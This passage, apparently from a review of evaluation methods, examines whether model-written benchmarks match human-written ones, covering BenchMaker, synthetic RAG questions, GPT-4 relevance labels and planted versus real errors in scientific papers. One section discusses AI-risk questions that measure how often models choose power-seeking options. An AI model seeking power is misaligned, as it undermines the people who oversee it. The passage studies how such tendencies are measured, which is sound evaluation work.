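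Low correlations are hard to interpret too, because random error in either benchmark lowers them. Let $\rho_H$ and $\rho_M$ be the reliabilities of the human-written and model-written benchmarks, meaning how well each would correlate with a fresh set of items of the same kind. The observed correlation is then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_H\,\rho_M}$$

If both reliabilities are 0.8, two benchmarks that measure exactly the same ability will correlate at only about 0.8. A builder can estimate the human-written benchmark's reliability, $\rho_H$, by splitting its items at random and correlating scores on the two halves. This slightly underestimates $\rho_H$ because each half has fewer items than the full benchmark. Without this estimate, the builder can't tell whether a correlation of 0.7 between the two benchmarks is low or as high as the reliabilities allow.

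*Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of the paper by Perlitz and colleagues, covers more than 40 benchmarks and shows that overlooked choices of method can significantly change the results of agreement testing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and finds that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

### BenchMaker's agreement with three human benchmarks

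BenchMaker has some of the highest agreement figures among general-purpose generators. Yuan and colleagues assess it on ten criteria, most of which compare it directly with a human-written benchmark. The table gives the results for language understanding, with GPT-4o mini as the generator and MMLU-Pro as the human-written benchmark.

| Criterion | Measure | MMLU-Pro | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
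| Label correctness | o3-mini's rating, with the human benchmark set to 1 | 1.000 | 1.032 |
| Task relevance | o3-mini's rating, on the same scale | 1.000 | 1.211 |
| Lexical diversity | Entropy of word frequencies | 10.404 | 10.166 |
| Semantic diversity | Average distance between items in meaning | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| Behaviour diversity | Average share of models that get one of two items right and the other wrong | 0.311 | 0.397 |
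| Difficulty control | Rank correlation of difficulty labels with real error rates | 0 | 0.461 |
| Difficulty boundary | Error rate on the hardest subset | 0.654 | 0.642 |
| Effectiveness | Correlation with scores on the human benchmark | – | 0.969 |
| Robustness | Correlation after rewording the task description | – | 0.982 |
| Efficiency | Cost and time per item | high | $0.005, 0.38 min |

Effectiveness measures how closely results on a model-written benchmark agree with results on a human-written one. For BenchMaker, it was 0.931 in mathematics and 0.946 in commonsense reasoning, and the average rank correlation was 0.967. Agreement depended heavily on the procedure around the generator. When GPT-4o mini wrote the items from a simple prompt, without BenchMaker's checks, the three correlations fell to between 0.654 and 0.867.

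The number of items also affects the correlation with MMLU-Pro, which was 0.898 with 125 items per subject instead of 500. Random error therefore accounts for much of the disagreement in a small benchmark.

None of the three generators that Yuan and colleagues tried was among the 21 evaluated models. Self-bias therefore can't have affected these correlations, and we can't use them to test for it.

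The 21 models also span a very wide range. Eleven have at most 8 billion parameters, some of them chatbots from 2023, and the strongest include DeepSeek-V3. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on both benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.969, a model's score on the generated benchmark would typically miss the value predicted from its human-written score by

$$20\sqrt{1-0.969^2}\approx 5 \text{ points}$$

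Two models 10 points apart on the human-written benchmark would then come out in the wrong order about one time in twelve, and two models 3 points apart about one time in three. A narrower range of models may also be why correlations with the same three human-written benchmarks were only 0.65 to 0.79 in the Silencer experiments before any remedy.

Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand. Three had wrong answer keys and three were confusing, an error rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The judge, o3-mini, flagged three of these six items and two others in which people had found no fault.

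This makes the label-correctness score of 1.032 less impressive than it looks. The score could mean that MMLU-Pro has more wrong answer keys than BenchMaker, or that o3-mini is better at detecting MMLU-Pro's kinds of mistakes. Checking 80 human-written items in the same way would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that faulty keys needn't undermine a ranking. Let $K$ be the share of items with faulty keys, and let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be two models' true accuracies on the rest. If both models match the faulty keys at the same rate, the measured gap between them is $(1-K)(\theta_A-\theta_B)$, which has the same sign as the true gap. But models can match faulty keys at very different rates, as in the earlier example of a generator and its rival. With 7.5% faulty keys, a model that matches 70% of them gains 3.75 percentage points on one that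 matches 20%.

### Choosing search settings and choosing a model

MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, but companies often need to test a system on their own documents. Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages related to the question and a language model answers from them. A company without test questions can have a model write some from its documents. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether such questions lead to the same choice of systems as human-written ones.

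The researchers used four collections of documents. SQuAD and ASQA are public question sets based on Wikipedia. Launchpad and Sales come from the software company Pegasystems and contain questions that people had asked its in-house assistants. The researchers took 94 to 100 human questions from each collection, and GPT-4o wrote 100 more from a sample of the documents. They left out any filter to see how generation performs without one.

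In one experiment, four systems all used GPT-4o mini to answer the questions and differed only in their search settings. They retrieved one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten, however weakly the passages matched the question. Agreement was moderate to high on most measures. Tau averaged 0.84 for BLEU, which measures the wording an answer shares with the reference answer. It averaged 0.67 for similarity of meaning, which corresponds to one of the six pairs of systems being ranked in the opposite order.

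This was a fairly easy test. More passages usually led to better answers on both kinds of benchmark, so any benchmark that rewards extra context would get most of the ranking right.

The results differed sharply on context precision, which measures how well the search puts the useful passages first. Tau averaged only 0.08. For GPT-4o's questions, the top passage usually contained everything needed, probably because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document. On most of the human-written sets, the system that used only one passage did clearly worse than the others. A company that relied on this measure with generated questions might conclude that one passage is enough and give its users poor answers.

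The other experiment kept the search settings fixed and changed the model that answers. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, though the Sales test did not include the Llama model. Here the rankings differed substantially, and tau was low or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure.

van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions is to blame. Outside SQuAD, GPT-4o's questions were more specific and technical than people's. A published GPT-4o question asks which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009, while a human one from the same collection asks how many state parks Virginia has, a number that changed over time. Different models handle vague questions differently, whereas a change of search settings leaves the answering style much the same. GPT-4o may also benefit from having written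 the questions, but the experiment had no second generator to test this.

In the human-written benchmarks for Launchpad and Sales, the reference answers began as the in-house assistant's replies, which an expert then edited, so they could favour whichever model ran the assistant. Such a bias can't fully explain the disagreement with the model-written benchmarks, because it also appeared on measures that don't use reference answers.

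Random error may explain some of it too. If five models are ranked at random, tau is negative 41% of the time, and with about 100 questions, closely matched models can easily swap places. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't test for significance because they had so few models. Comparing the model rankings from two halves of each human question set would have shown how consistently human-written questions rank the models.

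The study better supports using generated questions to tune search settings than to choose a model. In both cases, scores on the generated questions are too high, since every system did worse on the human-written ones.

### Search engines and GPT-4's labels

A test collection for a search engine needs queries, and labels for how relevant each retrieved passage is. Language models can supply both. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) studied a collection from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions. People wrote 51 of its 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 both labelled the passages on a four-point scale. Judging by the published figures, 35 search systems took part.

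GPT-4's labels were about a quarter of a point higher than the experts', and most systems scored higher on model-made queries or labels. The rank correlation (tau) between the human and model-made versions was moderate to high. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias affects absolute scores more than comparisons between systems, though GPT-based systems seemed to benefit most.

They tested that last point with a regression. The table shows its estimates for mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system puts relevant passages near the top. Each figure is a group's lead over systems that use neither GPT nor T5, with other features held equal.

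| Systems that use | Lead with human labels | Change with GPT-4's labels | Lead with GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT only | −0.051 | +0.032 | −0.019 |
| T5 only | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| GPT and T5 | +0.092 | −0.027 | +0.065 |

Lenient labels are a simpler explanation for the changes in relative scores than a bias towards GPT. When more passages count as relevant, weak systems have more room to gain, so scores move closer together. Here the weakest group gained most relative to the rest and the strongest lost most. The gap between those two groups shrank by about 40%, from 0.143 to 0.084, without changing their order. A bias towards GPT would fit the relative gain of GPT-only systems, but systems that combine GPT with T5 fell relative to the rest, although they also contain GPT.

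On NDCG, another common search score, the GPT-only systems' gain was 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that GPT-4's labels favour GPT-based systems is therefore weak.

The regression provides even less evidence about the queries, because it has no term for whether GPT-based systems do better on queries that GPT-4 wrote. That claim rests on charts of only 18 queries. The model-written queries were longer than human-written ones and less likely to start with "what".

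### Questions about AI risk

Questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would seek power, have no correct answer, so the key records which option shows the tendency, and the score is how often a model chooses it. Perez and colleagues had crowdworkers check their model-written questions, and the crowdworkers rated them as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. This was encouraging for generators of 2022, but it doesn't show that models would answer these questions the same way as human-written ones.

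The data on advanced AI risks include both model-written and human-written questions on 16 topics. People wrote roughly a third of the 24,500 questions. Claude 3 Haiku chooses the option that shows the tested tendency at different rates for the two kinds of question, with an average difference of 23 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the average difference is 14 points. The differences are statistically significant for 14 of the 16 topics.

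The largest gap is on power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking option on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. These results would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. However, the data contain power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions whose entire answer key is reversed. If the 88% comes from an uncorrected key, the real figure is 12%, and the gap is 13 points in the other direction.

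The two kinds of question are also formatted differently. The human-written ones have a fixed layout and end with "Answer:", and some offer up to eight options. The model-written ones use varying headings, never end with "Answer:" and always offer two options. Layout can affect a model's answers, so it may account for part of the gap. Putting both kinds into the same template before testing would remove this problem.

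Some model-written questions are broken. A few label one option as correct or include instructions on which to pick, others have options but no question, and some appear more than ten times. Yet when GPT-4o mini graded quality from 1 to 10, the model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The grader is itself a model and may be biased toward model-written text, but the human-written questions had faults too. When the two kinds give different results, those from the human-written questions aren't necessarily correct.

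New questions from a more recent model reduced the average gap to 2 or 3 points, but only when the prompt also listed topics taken from the human-written questions. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from differences in topic. Copying the human topics does not always improve a benchmark, since the human writers may have missed important ones.

### Real errors in scientific papers

The natural comparison for benchmarks that ask models to find errors is with mistakes that people really made. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 such mistakes from 83 papers. The researchers started with comments on withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. They used GPT-4o to remove comments that didn't point to a specific place in the paper or that needed outside evidence, then limited the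 set to recent papers, which left 273 candidates. From these they kept only errors that the paper's own authors had acknowledged, and two groups of people checked them.

The acknowledgement leaves little doubt that the error is real, which solves the main problem with planted errors. SPOT also gives some idea of what planted errors leave out. It has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures, and nine errors in statistics, materials or experimental set-up. A generator that edits only a paper's text, as in FLAWS, can't produce the image errors.

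Still, SPOT is not a representative sample of real errors, because it includes only errors that someone noticed, that the paper's authors acknowledged, and that are visible in the paper alone. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to find. Son and colleagues also removed many image duplications to keep them from dominating the set.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, finding 21.1% of the errors. It reported roughly four errors per paper, and only 6.1% of those matched the answer key. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

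Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the real errors in SPOT and 19.8% of the planted ones in FLAWS, but the tests differ in too many other ways to conclude that real errors are twice as hard to find. Son and colleagues tested an early preview of the model on SPOT. In SPOT, a model has to give the right location and describe the right problem, while in FLAWS it can name up to ten passages and only one has to match. The papers come from different fields, and many of SPOT's errors are in images. The models that generated the errors in FLAWS had also discarded every error they could find themselves.

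### Errors that experts plant

*SciReview* uses both people and models. Experts write a research text, and an expert in the field then plants a few conceptual errors in it and explains each one. The rules exclude errors that a reader could find by looking up a fact, as well as changes that make the text incoherent. Since people plant the errors, a generator's failure to follow instructions can't make the answer key wrong. But the builders sorted the errors by difficulty using several leading models, so the harder ones may be especially hard for those models, as Phang and colleagues found with human-written examples.

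Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models on the same texts and errors. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under a stricter rule that disqualifies any answer with a false alarm, GPT-5.4 scored 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about which errors are harder by comparing a score from SciReview with one from SPOT or FLAWS.

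Even with identical scoring, planted errors could give misleading results in two ways, according to Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The individual errors may be unlike those that researchers make, or the mix of errors may be wrong. Litvak worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures the researchers had collected.

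The mix matters because a total score is a weighted average. If a share $w_c$ of the errors are of kind $c$ and a model finds a share $r_c$ of them, its score is

$$R=\sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

Suppose a model finds 80% of altered statements and 20% of omissions. It scores 74% if one error in ten is an omission and 50% if half are. A benchmark builder can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only with a good estimate of how common each kind of error is in real papers. SPOT can't provide that estimate, because readers probably notice some kinds far more often than others.

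It is harder to tell whether individual errors are realistic. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measured this for multiplication problems. The researchers collected 100 worked solutions in which a model had made a calculation error. They cut each one off just before the error and had an error-planting program produce 10,000 candidates for the next step. Across the three models they tested, the real error was among the candidates in 95% to 99% of cases. Yet training on planted errors failed to teach models to correct themselves, which suggests that planted errors can look realistic without serving the purpose that real ones would.

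Planted errors have one clear advantage over SPOT's, which is that a reviewing system can also be tested on the same paper without the error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and also ran each system on clean copies, which let them measure false alarms. The comparison is useful even though the clean copies may contain real mistakes of their own.

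SPOT could be used in a similar way to test realism directly. Of its errors, 59 were acknowledged and corrected in print. A builder could take each corrected paper, have a generator plant an error of the same kind, and score the evaluated models the same way on the original faulty version and the planted one. If the models found real and planted errors at similar rates and ranked in the same order on both, planted errors would be a reasonable substitute for real ones of that kind.
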